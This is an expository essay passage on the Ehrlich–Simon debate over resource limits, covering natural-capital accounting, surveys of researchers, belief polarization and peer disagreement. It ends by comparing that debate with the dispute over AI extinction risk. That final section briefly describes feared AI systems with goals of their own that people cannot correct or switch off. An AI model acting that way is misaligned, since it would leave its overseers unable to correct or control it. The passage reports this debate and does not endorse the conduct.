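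The paper shows that able economists and ecologists could agree on a substantial text, but not that anyone had changed sides. It contains no forecast, and a reader could take "some period of time" to mean twenty years or five hundred. Neither Ehrlich nor Simon was an author. Dasgupta and Mäler had argued before the meeting that national accounts should include losses of natural capital, so they had little to concede.

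### A shared measure of wealth

*Are We Consuming Too Much?* (Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) tried to reconcile economists' and ecologists' intuitions in a leading economics journal. Six of its eleven authors were economists: Arrow, Dasgupta, Mäler, Lawrence Goulder, Geoffrey Heal and David Starrett. The others were Schneider and four ecologists: Ehrlich, Levin, Gretchen Daily and Brian Walker.

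Ehrlich put his name to some statements that Simon could have accepted. In setting out the case for optimism, he and his co-authors cite Barnett and Morse and write that price trends suggest resource scarcities "have not bitten as yet". They also say that a country can use up its minerals without harming later generations if it builds up enough other assets. The economists among them accepted in return that markets usually underprice natural resources, that growth in GDP (gross domestic product, the value of a country's yearly output) can hide a loss of wealth, and that living standards may be impossible to sustain if exhaustible resources are important enough.

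The authors used two tests of whether people consume too much. The usual economic test asks whether people would gain overall by consuming less now and investing more. This depends on how the return on investment compares with

r = ρ + ηg

where ρ is the discount people apply to well-being just because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The authors took ρ to be between 0 and 0.5 per cent, η between 2 and 4, and g to be 1.5 per cent a year, which puts r between 3 and 6.5 per cent. If investments earn more than r, people should invest more. American shares had returned 7.4 per cent a year since 1970, but Treasury bills, which carry almost no risk, had returned only 1.6 per cent. The authors thought the bills were the fairer comparison, so this calculation gave little support to the idea that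 people consume too much. They still concluded that consumption was probably too high, mainly because natural resources were too cheap.

Their second test was sustainability, which they defined as the requirement that V, the discounted total of present and future well-being, should not fall. If technology and population stay the same, this holds as long as a country's wealth does not fall:

change in wealth = p₁ΔK + p₂ΔH + p₃ΔN

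ΔK is the change in produced capital such as machines and buildings, ΔH the change in human capital such as education and skills, and ΔN the change in natural capital. Each p is an accounting price, the amount by which one more unit of that capital would raise present and future well-being. If the total is negative, people are maintaining part of their present living standard by running down their capital.

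Suppose that in one year a country adds $10 billion worth of machines and buildings and $4 billion worth of skills, and clears 1,000 square kilometres of forest. If the forest is worth $10 million per square kilometre as timber, the country loses $10 billion of natural capital, and its wealth rises by $4 billion. But if the forest also provided flood prevention and soil protection worth another $5 million per square kilometre, the loss is $15 billion and wealth falls by $1 billion. GDP could rise in either case.

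Economists and ecologists can therefore share the formula and still disagree about the answer. Someone who thinks machines and skills are poor substitutes for forests will give forests a high accounting price, which should rise steeply as forests disappear. The old argument about the elasticity of substitution becomes an argument about prices that nobody can observe in a market. This is progress, because researchers can try to estimate what a particular forest does for the people downstream.

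### Which countries were getting poorer

Arrow and colleagues applied the measure using World Bank data for about 1970 to 2001. In Bangladesh, net investment in produced capital was 7.9 per cent of GDP and spending on education was 1.5 per cent. They added these together and subtracted losses of forest (1.4 per cent) and fuels (0.6 per cent) and the damage from carbon dioxide (0.25 per cent), which left 7.1 per cent. They assumed that a year's GDP was 15 per cent of the country's wealth, so wealth grew by about 1.1 per cent a year. But the population grew by 2.2 per cent a year, so wealth per person fell by 1.1 per cent. They then added 1.4 percentage points for improving technology, which turned the fall into a rise of 0.3 per cent.

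The table shows the same calculation for all the countries and regions they studied, in per cent a year.

| Country or region | Wealth per person, before technology | Wealth per person, with technology | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | −1.09 | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| India | −0.57 | 0.54 | 2.96 |
| Nepal | −0.24 | 0.63 | 1.86 |
| Pakistan | −1.35 | 0.59 | 2.21 |
| China | 2.06 | 8.33 | 7.77 |
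| Sub-Saharan Africa | −3.05 | −2.58 | −0.01 |
| Middle East and North Africa | −3.43 | −3.82 | 0.74 |
| United Kingdom | 1.30 | 2.29 | 2.19 |
| United States | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.99 |

At the rate in the table, the average person in sub-Saharan Africa would lose half their wealth in a little over 25 years, even though GDP per person barely changed. In the Middle East and North Africa, GDP per person rose while wealth per person fell, because these countries were using up oil and gas worth about a quarter of their GDP each year. Arrow and colleagues thought the poorest countries both consumed and invested too little, because their economies were so unproductive. They also suspected that rich countries had good results partly because poor countries sold them timber and other natural products too cheaply.

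In all four South Asian countries, whether wealth per person rises or falls depends on the allowance for technology. Nordhaus had found the same sensitivity to technological progress when he criticised World3. The allowance is also likely to be too large, because when a country extracts more and more of its natural resources and the statistics leave this out, the extra output looks like better technology.

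The figures are uncertain for other reasons too. If a year's GDP is only 10 per cent of wealth, which would mean the countries were richer to begin with, wealth per person falls slightly in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and the United States. The estimates leave out fisheries, soil, water and biodiversity, which ecologists worry about most, and use largely market prices for the losses they include. Both choices make the results look better than they should. Someone who holds the substitution view could object that discoveries of new ore and oil did not count as additions to wealth. They were excluded because the Earth's total stock is fixed. That reasoning is correct for absolute scarcity, but it means that companies are recorded as depleting natural capital even when they find more copper than they mine.

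The authors also warned that average values understate the risk from thresholds. A clear, shallow lake can absorb some phosphorus from farms and sewage without much harm. With more phosphorus, algae cloud the water and the plants on the bottom die for lack of light. The mud then releases its own phosphorus, which feeds more algae, and the lake can turn from clear to murky within a month. An accounting price based on the years when the lake stayed clear would be far too low.

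Dasgupta developed these ideas in *The Economics of Biodiversity*, a review that the British Treasury commissioned and published in 2021. According to estimates in the review, produced capital per person doubled worldwide between 1992 and 2014 and human capital per person rose by about 13 per cent, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 per cent. Part of that fall came from population growth of about a third, and the total stock of natural capital fell by only about a fifth. World Bank accounts published in 2024 show total wealth per person rising by about a fifth between 1995 and 2020. The two results are compatible, because gains in machines and skills can outweigh losses of nature in the total. Whether they do so in reality depends again on the accounting prices.

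Dasgupta, one of the most respected economists in the field, also argued in the review that world output cannot grow for ever, because people depend on a finite biosphere and can use it only so efficiently. This is the long-run form of the limits view, and most of his colleagues have not accepted this conclusion.

### What researchers in each field believe

Surveys can show how widely researchers share the views of these eleven authors, who can't speak for two whole disciplines. In 2015 Stefan Drews and Jeroen van den Bergh surveyed researchers in economics, the environmental social sciences and the natural sciences about economic growth and the environment. They invited 7,434 authors of journal articles, and 814 replied. *Scientists' views on economic growth versus the environment* (2017) reports the results, and Drews's doctoral thesis, *Public and Scientific Opinion on Climate Policy,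 Economic Growth and the Environment* (2016), gives a fuller account.

One question asked when economic growth in rich countries would permanently end.

| Field | Respondents | Within 50 years | Never | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth economists | 34 | 21% | 56% | 12% |
| Growth economists who also study the environment | 31 | 26% | 39% | 19% |
| Environmental and resource economists | 228 | 15% | 50% | 23% |
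| Other economists | 75 | 22% | 37% | 27% |
| Ecological economists | 131 | 41% | 20% | 28% |
| Other environmental social scientists | 156 | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| Environmental scientists | 159 | 44% | 20% | 21% |

Environmental economists and ecological economists both study the environment for a living, but half of the environmental economists thought growth would never end, compared with a fifth of the ecological economists. Political views explain part of the pattern. For each step to the right on a seven-point scale, the odds of expecting an end to growth, as opposed to endless growth, fell by about a third. But when Drews adjusted for politics, age and other characteristics, those odds were still seven times as high for environmental scientists as for environmental economists.

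The question tests the limits view only imperfectly, because growth could end for reasons unrelated to nature, such as an ageing population. Among the 544 respondents who did not rule out an end to growth, 53 per cent considered environmental problems a very important cause. Scarce energy and materials were the next most common choices, so most of them probably had natural limits in mind.

Researchers agreed much more on some other questions. About 80 per cent thought GDP is a flawed measure of social welfare, with little difference between fields. While 73 per cent rejected the idea that technology can solve all the environmental problems that come with growth, 62 per cent also disagreed that growth always harms the environment. The typical growth rates they wanted rich countries to aim for were only a percentage point apart, at 2 per cent for most economists and 1 per cent for ecological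 economists and environmental scientists, though 43 per cent of respondents did not name a rate.

Researchers were more pessimistic about climate change than about growth in general. Sixty-one per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that world output could keep growing at its usual pace while warming stayed below 2°C. Growth economists were only slightly more hopeful than the rest. The question's wording may have encouraged pessimism, since respondents read that emissions per unit of output had fallen by less than 1.5 per cent a year since 1970 and would now have to fall by 4.4 per cent. The answers also suggest that the fields disagree less when a question has a definite target and date.

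The survey's main weakness is that few mainstream economists took part. The blog post *Whither economics* (2017) reports that 22 per cent of the invited authors from an environmental economics journal replied, but only 3 per cent of those from the five most prestigious general economics journals. A word search found only six items in the *American Economic Review* since 1946 containing a word beginning with "ecol". Most economists have therefore neither joined nor rejected the agreement, because they work on other subjects. More than two-thirds of the respondents also placed themselves left of centre, so the overall averages are a poor guide to the views of researchers as a whole. The comparisons between fields are more useful.

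For a newer survey, *Shades of green growth scepticism among climate policy researchers* (2023), King, Savin and Drews wrote to about 15,000 addresses in late 2021 and received 789 replies, a response rate of about 5 per cent. They classed 27 per cent of respondents as supporting green growth (continuing to pursue growth while making it compatible with the environment), 45 per cent as supporting agrowth (ignoring GDP as a goal) and 28 per cent as supporting degrowth (deliberately reducing production and consumption in rich countries).

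The green growth group included 37 per cent of engineers and other applied scientists, 34 per cent of economists, 28 per cent of natural scientists and about 15 per cent of social scientists other than economists. King and colleagues counted ecological economists as social scientists, which probably widened the gap between economists and other social scientists. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. complained that no group of researchers reached even 40 per cent support for green growth (Pielke, *Does Climate Research have an Anti-Growth Problem?*). That is true of the disciplines, but more than half of the researchers from outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, supported it, compared with about 14 per cent of those from the European Union. Researchers may therefore doubt the value of further growth partly because their own countries are already rich.

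These figures probably overstate how many researchers reject green growth. King and colleagues inferred people's positions, rather than asking for them directly, from their responses to three statements: that growth is essential for life satisfaction, that it is necessary to pay for environmental protection, and that rich countries may have to give it up so that poor people can live decently. They classified people with middling responses as agrowth supporters, whether or not those people wanted governments to ignore GDP.

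In the 2015 survey, the share of researchers favouring green growth depended on how it was measured. When researchers chose a policy directly, 42 per cent picked green growth, 31 per cent agrowth and 17 per cent degrowth. Drews, Savin and van den Bergh (2019), in *Opinion clusters in academic and public debates on growth-vs-environment*, later sorted the same researchers by their answers to sixteen statements, leaving out those with missing answers, and only 31 per cent fell into the green growth group. That is close to the 27 per cent found in 2021, so there is little sign that opinion changed much between the two surveys. Drews and colleagues also compared the researchers with about 1,000 members of the Spanish public and found the researchers' opinions more polarised.

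The three statements in the 2021 survey were mostly about whether growth is worth having, and none was about whether it can continue indefinitely. The survey is therefore better evidence of researchers' goals than of the limits they expect.

It also asked which policies were important for reducing emissions. Researchers in the degrowth group rated carbon taxes about as highly as those in the green growth group did. These taxes charge polluters for an externality, as economists and ecologists had recommended in their joint papers. But the degrowth group was much keener on direct regulation and much less keen on cap-and-trade, in which governments limit total emissions and let companies trade permits.

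Researchers can support a carbon tax without agreeing about the future of growth, because charging for damage makes sense on either view. Arrow and colleagues likewise wrote in 2004 that better pricing of natural resources was justified whether or not a country's wealth was falling. This made it easier for economists and ecologists to agree on policy, but their agreement did not settle whether or when growth will meet a limit.

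## Why the evidence did not bring the camps together

Economists and ecologists agreed on a good deal in their joint papers, but surveys found them still far apart on whether growth can continue. By then they shared decades of evidence, including predicted famines that did not happen and metals that became cheaper. Several explanations are possible for why this evidence changed so few minds, and each fits some cases better than others.

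### Five explanations

Perhaps the two camps were forecasting different things. Economists mostly studied prices and living standards, while ecologists studied soils, forests and species. This fits the failed rematch of 1995, when Ehrlich and Schneider wanted to bet on the environment and Simon on human welfare. Simon compared the environment to a running track, and Collins replies that improving athletes would do even better on a good track. He does not expect environmental damage to make the average person in a rich country poorer in 2050 than in 2011, but he expects it to leave them poorer than they could have been. An economist who predicts progress and an ecologist who predicts losses can therefore both be right. This explanation does not fit the 1980 wager, though, because both sides signed a contract that named five metals, and Ehrlich still said afterwards that the result meant nothing.

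The camps may also have had different periods in mind. That could explain why the evidence did not settle the dispute over *The Limits to Growth*, since its simulations and its critics' forecasts both showed growth until about 2015. It does not explain the dispute over famine, because Ehrlich forecast famines first for the 1970s and later for the 1980s, and went on defending his message after both decades had passed.

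A third possible explanation is that the camps have different values. Sabin asks whether people would want to live on the planet that growth is creating, even if Simon was right that they can adapt to it and prosper. Price data cannot settle this question. The explanation fits the 2021 survey of climate policy researchers well, since its questions were mostly about whether growth is worth having. It does not fit the 2005 oil bet, because Simmons and Tierney could have had identical values and still disagreed about whether oil would cost $200 a barrel.

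People can also protect a theory with an auxiliary assumption, a belief that connects the theory with an observation. In a 1994 essay that Sabin quotes, Ehrlich and his co-authors wrote that a population of 5.5 billion had "clearly exceeded the capacity of Earth to sustain it", and they put the best number at 1.5 to 2 billion. The population has since grown to 8.3 billion, and people live several years longer on average. But anyone who assumes that humanity is living off its natural capital can accept these facts and still think the essay was right. Simon's supporters protected their theory in a similar way when they blamed governments for bad environmental trends.

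Some ecologists revised their theory instead of protecting it in this way. At the Stockholm meeting, held the same year as Ehrlich's essay, four of them gave up the idea of a fixed carrying capacity, which had been central to the 1968 argument.

Sabin thinks that opponents sometimes improve each other's arguments, but that Ehrlich and Simon made each other's worse because both had a public eager for dramatic claims and neither would concede anything. In his more exuberant moments, Simon said that people would learn to make copper from other metals and that the population could keep growing for thousands of years, but he never credibly explained how.

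If audiences were the cause, the same person should sound more moderate with a different audience, and Ehrlich did. He was more cautious when he wrote with economists in 2004 and when he discussed markets privately with a friend than he was in public interviews.

Politics made it harder to concede a point in public. Sabin quotes the conservative judge Richard Posner, who wrote that Ehrlich had helped people who consider environmentalism "a lunatic movement" by "repeatedly crying wolf". Fred Smith, who ran a free-market think tank, dismissed warnings about climate change as the work of "new Malthusians" who wanted more power for government. An ecologist who publicly admitted that the famine forecast was wrong would have given such critics another argument against acting on the climate.

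The wish to please an audience does not explain all of the disagreement, however. Researchers answering a questionnaire had no public to please, and their answers still differed by discipline. Some people also believed in scarcity when it cost them money. According to Sabin, American solar companies planned too ambitiously because they expected fossil fuels and the silicon in solar panels to become much more expensive. Several large ones went bankrupt, partly because of these plans and partly because of Chinese subsidies to their competitors.

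The wager is the hardest case for most of these explanations. The contract specified what would be measured and when, and the price of tin does not depend on anyone's values. The rewards of having an audience may explain why Ehrlich conceded nothing in public, but they do not explain why other scientists, with no reputation at stake in the bet, kept their views after seeing the same fall in prices. Auxiliary assumptions can explain this, and relying on them was not necessarily unreasonable.

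### How one observation can move people apart

Let H be the claim that limits on resources will constrain people within decades, and A the claim that prices track scarcity. Suppose the two claims are independent. The table gives the chance that metal prices fall over ten years for each combination of H and A being true or false. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| | Prices track scarcity (A) | Prices do not track scarcity |
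|---|---|---|
| Limits bind within decades (H) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Limits do not bind | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If prices track scarcity, they are unlikely to fall when limits are close and likely to fall when they are not. If prices do not track scarcity, they are about as likely to fall as not. A fall is then slightly more likely when limits are close, perhaps because companies that do not foresee a shortage mine and sell their ore too fast.

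Take an economist who gives H a probability of 20 per cent and A a probability of 90 per cent. Prices then fall. For the economist, the chance of this was

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24 if limits bind

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68 if they do not

The new probability of H is therefore

(0.2 × 0.24) / (0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.68) = 0.08

An ecologist gives H a probability of 80 per cent and A only 10 per cent. She puts the chance of a fall in prices at 0.56 if limits bind and 0.52 if they do not, so the fall raises her probability of H slightly, to 81 per cent. The next table also shows what each of them would have concluded if prices had risen.

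| | Economist | Ecologist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of H at the start | 20% | 80% |
| After a fall in prices | 8% | 81% |
| After a rise in prices | 37% | 79% |
| Probability of A at the start | 90% | 10% |
| After a fall in prices | 91% | 5% |

Both have followed the rules of probability and accept every number in the first table. Yet the gap between them on H has grown from 60 to 73 percentage points, and they also disagree more about prices.

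Psychologists call this belief polarization, and many have treated it as a plain error of reasoning. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when it is an error. They considered two people who agree on how likely each observation is in every possible situation but start with different beliefs about which situation they are in. If those background beliefs affect the observation only through the disputed hypothesis, both people must change their views in the same direction. If a background belief affects the observation by another route, as A does here, they can move in opposite directions.

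One of their examples is an unfinished game of chess between Smith and Jones. Two spectators agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is. When Jern and colleagues set the probabilities at random, people with different starting beliefs still moved apart in 5 to 12 per cent of trials, depending on the set-up.

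They also ran an experiment in which 417 people diagnosed an imaginary patient. Participants saw a chart of how common four diseases were, two in each of two classes, and said which class they thought the patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two contradictory test results. For one group, the result that contradicted the likelier class pointed to a rare disease, so it was sensible to dismiss it as an error and become more confident. When the researchers reminded participants that the tests couldn't both be accurate, 43 per cent of this group became more confident, compared with 22 per cent of a control group. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less confident, even though participants had the same reason to become more confident. Jern and colleagues describe the support for their theory as "qualified". The experiment shows that people's beliefs can diverge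 for good reasons, but not that this is usually why they diverge.

The ecologist's increase in confidence is small, and small changes in her assumptions would reverse it. A fall in prices would lower her probability of H if she gave A more than one chance in six. It would also lower that probability, to 78 per cent, if the 0.6 in the first table were 0.5. Distrust of prices is therefore a reason to give them little weight. To count a fall as support for limits, she would need a further reason, such as the idea that companies sell too fast when they do not know what is coming.

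More price data of the same kind would do little to bring these two together. Ten price falls in a row, treated as separate pieces of evidence, would leave the ecologist's probability of H at 85 per cent. Evidence about A would help much more. If she became convinced after the first fall that prices track scarcity, her probability of H would drop to 53 per cent, and the economist's would be 7 per cent. The reliability of prices is a crux for them, a question whose answer would bring their probabilities closer together. Norgaard and his critics were arguing about this question, which re-running the bet could not settle.

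### When an assumption becomes an excuse

The ecologist cannot become more confident whatever happens. She thought there was a 55 per cent chance of a fall, which would take her to just over 81 per cent, and a 45 per cent chance of a rise, which would take her to just under 79. The weighted average of the two is 80 per cent, where she started. The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, calls this the martingale property. People who follow the standard rules of probability cannot expect new evidence to strengthen their view on average, because they would then have reason to strengthen it already. As he points out in *Rational Polarization*, no set of background beliefs can justify polarization that a person could have predicted. (Dorst thinks that some predictable polarization is rational all the same, and that the standard rules need changing.)

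Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer after every spin that a roulette wheel favours red, whether the ball lands on red, black or green. They call this "inevitable belief reinforcement" and consider it clearly irrational.

An assumption is an excuse if a person uses it only when the result goes against them. Anyone who defends Ehrlich by saying that metal prices are not evidence about limits has to say the same when prices rise. But Ehrlich's group would surely have treated a win as support. Even if they called metals a poor measure before the bet, as the Ehrlichs maintain, that does not explain why a rise would have been better evidence than a fall. Norgaard is closer to the ecologist in the example, because his argument that traders may be ignorant applies whether prices rise or fall.

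The same test applies to Simon's supporters. If they blame governments for a bad trend such as rising carbon dioxide, they cannot fairly credit free markets with good trends that governments also influenced, such as cleaner air and the fall in tin and tungsten prices that won Simon most of his cheque.

### Which camp predicted something new

Scientists also protect their theories from bad results. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, argued in *Science and Pseudoscience* that they are often right to do so. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of central claims and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which its supporters adjust when a prediction fails. For example, if a planet strays from the path that Newton's laws imply, astronomers keep the laws and look for an unknown planet that could be pulling it off course.

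Adjustments should be judged by whether they lead to discoveries. A progressive programme predicts surprising facts that turn out to be true, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return. In a degenerating programme, people invent explanations for the facts after the event. A prediction counts as new only if neither the rival programme nor common opinion would have led people to expect the same thing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*.

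The core claim of the limits view is that invention will come too late, while that of the substitution view is that rising prices will prompt it in time. The table shows how some of the main predictions fare under Lakatos's test.

| Camp | Prediction | Did the other camp expect it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | No | Wrong |
| Limits | Five metals become dearer by 1990 | No | Wrong |
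| Limits | Food per person falls steeply from the mid-1990s | No | Wrong |
| Limits | Carbon dioxide and temperatures rise by 2004 | Largely | Right |
| Substitution | The five metals do not become dearer by 1990 | No | Right |
| Substitution | Food per person rises although cropland per person falls | No | Right |
| Substitution | Pine timber becomes cheaper after 1996 | Probably not | Wrong |

On this count the substitution view was the more progressive programme from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Its best success is in food, since Simon was partly lucky with metals. His theory implied that more food would come from less land per person, which people who believed in limits denied. However, public research was responsible for much of the progress that he credited to markets.

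The limits view has a better record on damage that nobody pays for, and ozone is the clearest case. Sabin argues that governments would never have agreed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals responsible, if scientists had not raised the alarm about the thinning ozone layer. The danger was real and no market price reflected it, which fits the ecologists' view, but industry then found other chemicals to use, as economists would expect. Ozone does not confirm the core of either programme, because invention removed the limit in time, but a treaty prompted that invention rather than a rising price.

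Lakatos warned against judging a research programme quickly, because a programme can take decades to produce results and a degenerating one can recover. Copernicus's theory implied that nearer stars would appear to shift against more distant ones as the Earth orbits the Sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that nobody detected the shift for nearly three centuries, until 1838, and that astronomers were right to keep the theory in the meantime. Someone who holds the limits view can hope for a similar vindication, but astronomers had many other successful predictions to rely on while they waited.

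Lakatos also thought it honest to stay with a failing research programme, as long as its supporters keep a public record of its failures. Ehrlich kept that record badly when he described his failed famine forecast as too optimistic. Simon kept it better on timber, though he was as reluctant as Ehrlich to question his larger theory.

### What an outsider should believe

A reader outside both camps cannot check most of the evidence herself, so she must decide how far to trust each side. The obvious answer is to settle somewhere in the middle. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) gives the best-known argument for a view of this kind, called the equal weight view. It concerns epistemic peers, people you consider as likely as you to be right when you disagree.

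Suppose you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races, and after a close finish you are equally confident that different horses won. Elga argues that you should now think it equally likely that either of you is right. If you instead gave yourself a 70 per cent chance in every disagreement, then after a hundred disagreements you would believe you had been right in about seventy and were therefore the better judge, even though you had learned only that you often disagree. Kelly explains that, on the equal weight view, you should both suspend judgement about the race until more evidence comes in.

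Critics object that the view would leave people with no convictions, because intelligent and well-informed people disagree about nearly every interesting question. Some philosophers accept this consequence. Jonathan Matheson applies his version of the view to everyday disputes, in which people have not shared all their evidence and may have argued for generations. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his work reports that he is willing to accept the sceptical result.

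Elga does not think the view leads there. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They also disagree about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she has grounds to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too, even if she sets aside her own reasoning about it. She does not count Beth as a peer and so does not have to give Beth's opinion equal weight. If she thinks Beth is wrong often enough about the related questions, Beth's disagreement should even make her more confident.

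Ehrlich and Simon disagreed about whether prices measure scarcity, whether capital can replace nature, whether more people means more solutions, and whether markets or governments do more harm. Each could take the other's answers as evidence that the other was a poor judge of the future. This helps explain why two able men could know each other's arguments for decades without changing their minds.

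This justification is weak because it works equally well for both men. Each judged the other's reliability by beliefs that were themselves in dispute and could all have been wrong together. Ehrlich and Simon were also equally scornful of each other, so neither could rely on how absurd the other sounded. Elga discusses two friends who split a modest restaurant bill, where one calculates a share of $28 and the other $280. The first friend may reasonably trust the smaller figure because the larger one is plainly absurd. But if each finds the other's answer equally absurd, and each has been right in about half of their past disputes of this kind, neither has an advantage.

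An outsider who has not taken sides on any of the linked questions has no such reason to prefer either camp, so she can sensibly start in the middle. If she gives both H and A a probability of 50 per cent in the earlier example, the fall in prices lowers her probability for H to 40 per cent. The economist's and the ecologist's new probabilities for H average about 45 per cent, so in this case splitting the difference gives her nearly the same answer as reasoning for herself.

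She can leave the middle, because Elga allows people to judge an adviser's reliability by track record and to rate the same adviser differently on different subjects. Economists have the better record on whether food or minerals will run short within a few decades, so she should lean clearly towards them on that question. She should lean towards ecologists and other natural scientists on whether growth is damaging things that have no price, such as the climate and the ozone layer. Neither camp has a record on whether growth can continue for centuries, so she has much less reason to leave the middle on that question.

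Counting experts does not help much to settle the disagreement. Elga accepts that ninety-nine peers should outweigh one person's own judgement, but only if they reached their conclusions independently. Many environmental economists in the 2015 survey expected growth never to end, but they did not form that view entirely independently, because people in one field learn from the same teachers and read the same journals. Someone who disagrees with most of their own field provides better evidence, since shared training is less likely to explain their view. Dasgupta's conclusion that world output cannot grow for ever therefore deserves more weight than the same conclusion from an ecologist, and Ehrlich's private admission about markets deserves more weight than an economist's praise of them.

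## The comparison with the dispute over AI risk

Some writers treat the resource dispute as a guide to a newer dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who take the risk seriously fear that companies will build systems more capable than humans, with goals of their own, and will be unable to correct them or switch them off. Sceptics think such systems are far away, that AI will remain a tool, or that people will deal with problems as they appear.

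Individual estimates of the risk cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent. According to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. Groups give less extreme answers. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and an average of 16.2 per cent. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk averaged 50.5 per cent beforehand, but many had probably come because they were already worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI will kill more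 than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Their median was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly, and 10 per cent if it can match or surpass the best humans by 2030.

### Who draws the comparison

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) likens Ehrlich to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who did more than almost anyone to develop and spread the case that AI could kill everyone. The essay appeared just after Yudkowsky wrote about the danger in *Time* and Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. It opposes such measures, arguing that fear of overpopulation led to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and that slowing AI would cause deaths by delaying new drugs.

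The essay calls both men fatalists who leave people nothing to do but wait for death. That is unfair to Yudkowsky, who proposed drastic action. The essay itself reports that he wanted governments to track the sale of AI chips and destroy rogue data centres by airstrike.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington puts AI at the end of a list of panics that includes the population bomb and peak oil. He recommends Sabin's book about the wager, and he worries that exaggerated fear will lead to regulation that holds back economies and hurts poorer people most.

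After Ehrlich died in March 2026, James Pethokoukis, an advocate of faster technological progress, wrote *America's worst public intellectual, RIP* in Faster, Please! He asked readers to imagine Yudkowsky with Ehrlich's audience. Ehrlich had appeared on *The Tonight Show* about 20 times between 1968 and 1981. Pethokoukis thought it was hard to say whether similar exposure would change public opinion about AI.

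Ben Landau-Taylor offered a general theory the following month in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). In his account, intellectuals describe a danger that could destroy civilisation if it became extreme enough. Some then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. The public waits for twenty or thirty years and then loses interest. He places *The Population Bomb*, *The Limits to Growth* and fear of AI in this series, but accepts that each warning must be judged on its merits.

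The computer scientist Recht (2026) uses the comparison differently in *The Doom Franchise*. He thinks World3 made Ehrlich's rough calculations look scientifically rigorous, and that computer forecasts now do the same for fears about AI. He objects that such forecasts let technical experts take decisions that belong to the public. But he also reads the forecasts as descriptions of what the AI companies are trying to build, and says people should be frightened by what those companies want.

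Other writers make related arguments without comparing the two disputes. Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at the RAND Corporation, calls forecasts of extinction from AI "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions that nobody can test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Noahpinion does not mention AI, but argues that Ehrlich's failure is no reason to ignore other warnings. The environmental writer Bill McKibben wants people to think hard about AI because they ignored early warnings about climate change, as The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* reports with disapproval.

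### The argument from failed prophecy

Most of these comparisons rest on the argument that past warnings of catastrophe failed, so this one probably will too. Ehrlich's record can count against Yudkowsky only through something the two men share. If they share a gloomy temperament or a public with an appetite for disaster, the warning's popularity is poor evidence that it is true. But neither is evidence that the warning is false, because gloomy people can also be right.

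A shared method of reasoning would matter more. According to Noahpinion, Ehrlich extended a trend and ignored the countermeasures people would take. Recht sees the same mistake in the AI forecasts, which he summarises as the claim that intelligence grows exponentially until everyone dies. His criticism is only partly fair. A trend in AI capabilities can suggest when very powerful systems will arrive, but the claim that they would kill people depends on a separate argument, that nobody will have learned to control them by then. Ehrlich's mistake is a good reason to examine that argument closely, but it doesn't show that countermeasures against AI risk will work.

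Yudkowsky's forecast, unlike Ehrlich's, is also conditional. Ehrlich predicted famine in the 1970s whatever governments did. Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone builds an AI much more intelligent than humans, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Years without a disaster refute Ehrlich's forecast, but they hardly test Yudkowsky's until such a system exists. Pessimists Archive complains that Yudkowsky will never name a date by which he would admit he was wrong. The demand is reasonable, but he could meet it by describing the system he considers dangerous instead of naming a year. Without a description, he could always say that the system has not been built yet.

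Some lists of failed prophecies also misstate the prophecies. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) opens by quoting Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI "can kill us all" by the end of the decade. But the editorial's own text shows he wrote that people building AI believe it *could*. The editorial pairs this with a 2018 warning from Greta Thunberg that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. She gave five years as the deadline for ending fossil fuel use, so humanity's survival beyond it does not refute her warning.

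The result also depends on which warnings go on the list and what counts as coming true.

| Warning | What people feared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Air war (1930s) | The end of European civilisation | Bombing devastated cities, and the war killed about 7% of Europeans |
| Famine (1968) | Hundreds of millions of deaths | No famine on that scale |
| Industrial pollution (1970s) | A barren, poisoned world | Rich countries passed laws and cleaned up much of it |
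| Ozone loss (1980s) | Widespread harm from ultraviolet light | A treaty phased out the chemicals |
| Greenhouse gases (1980s) | Anything from disruption to an uninhabitable planet | Temperatures rose, and the planet is still habitable |
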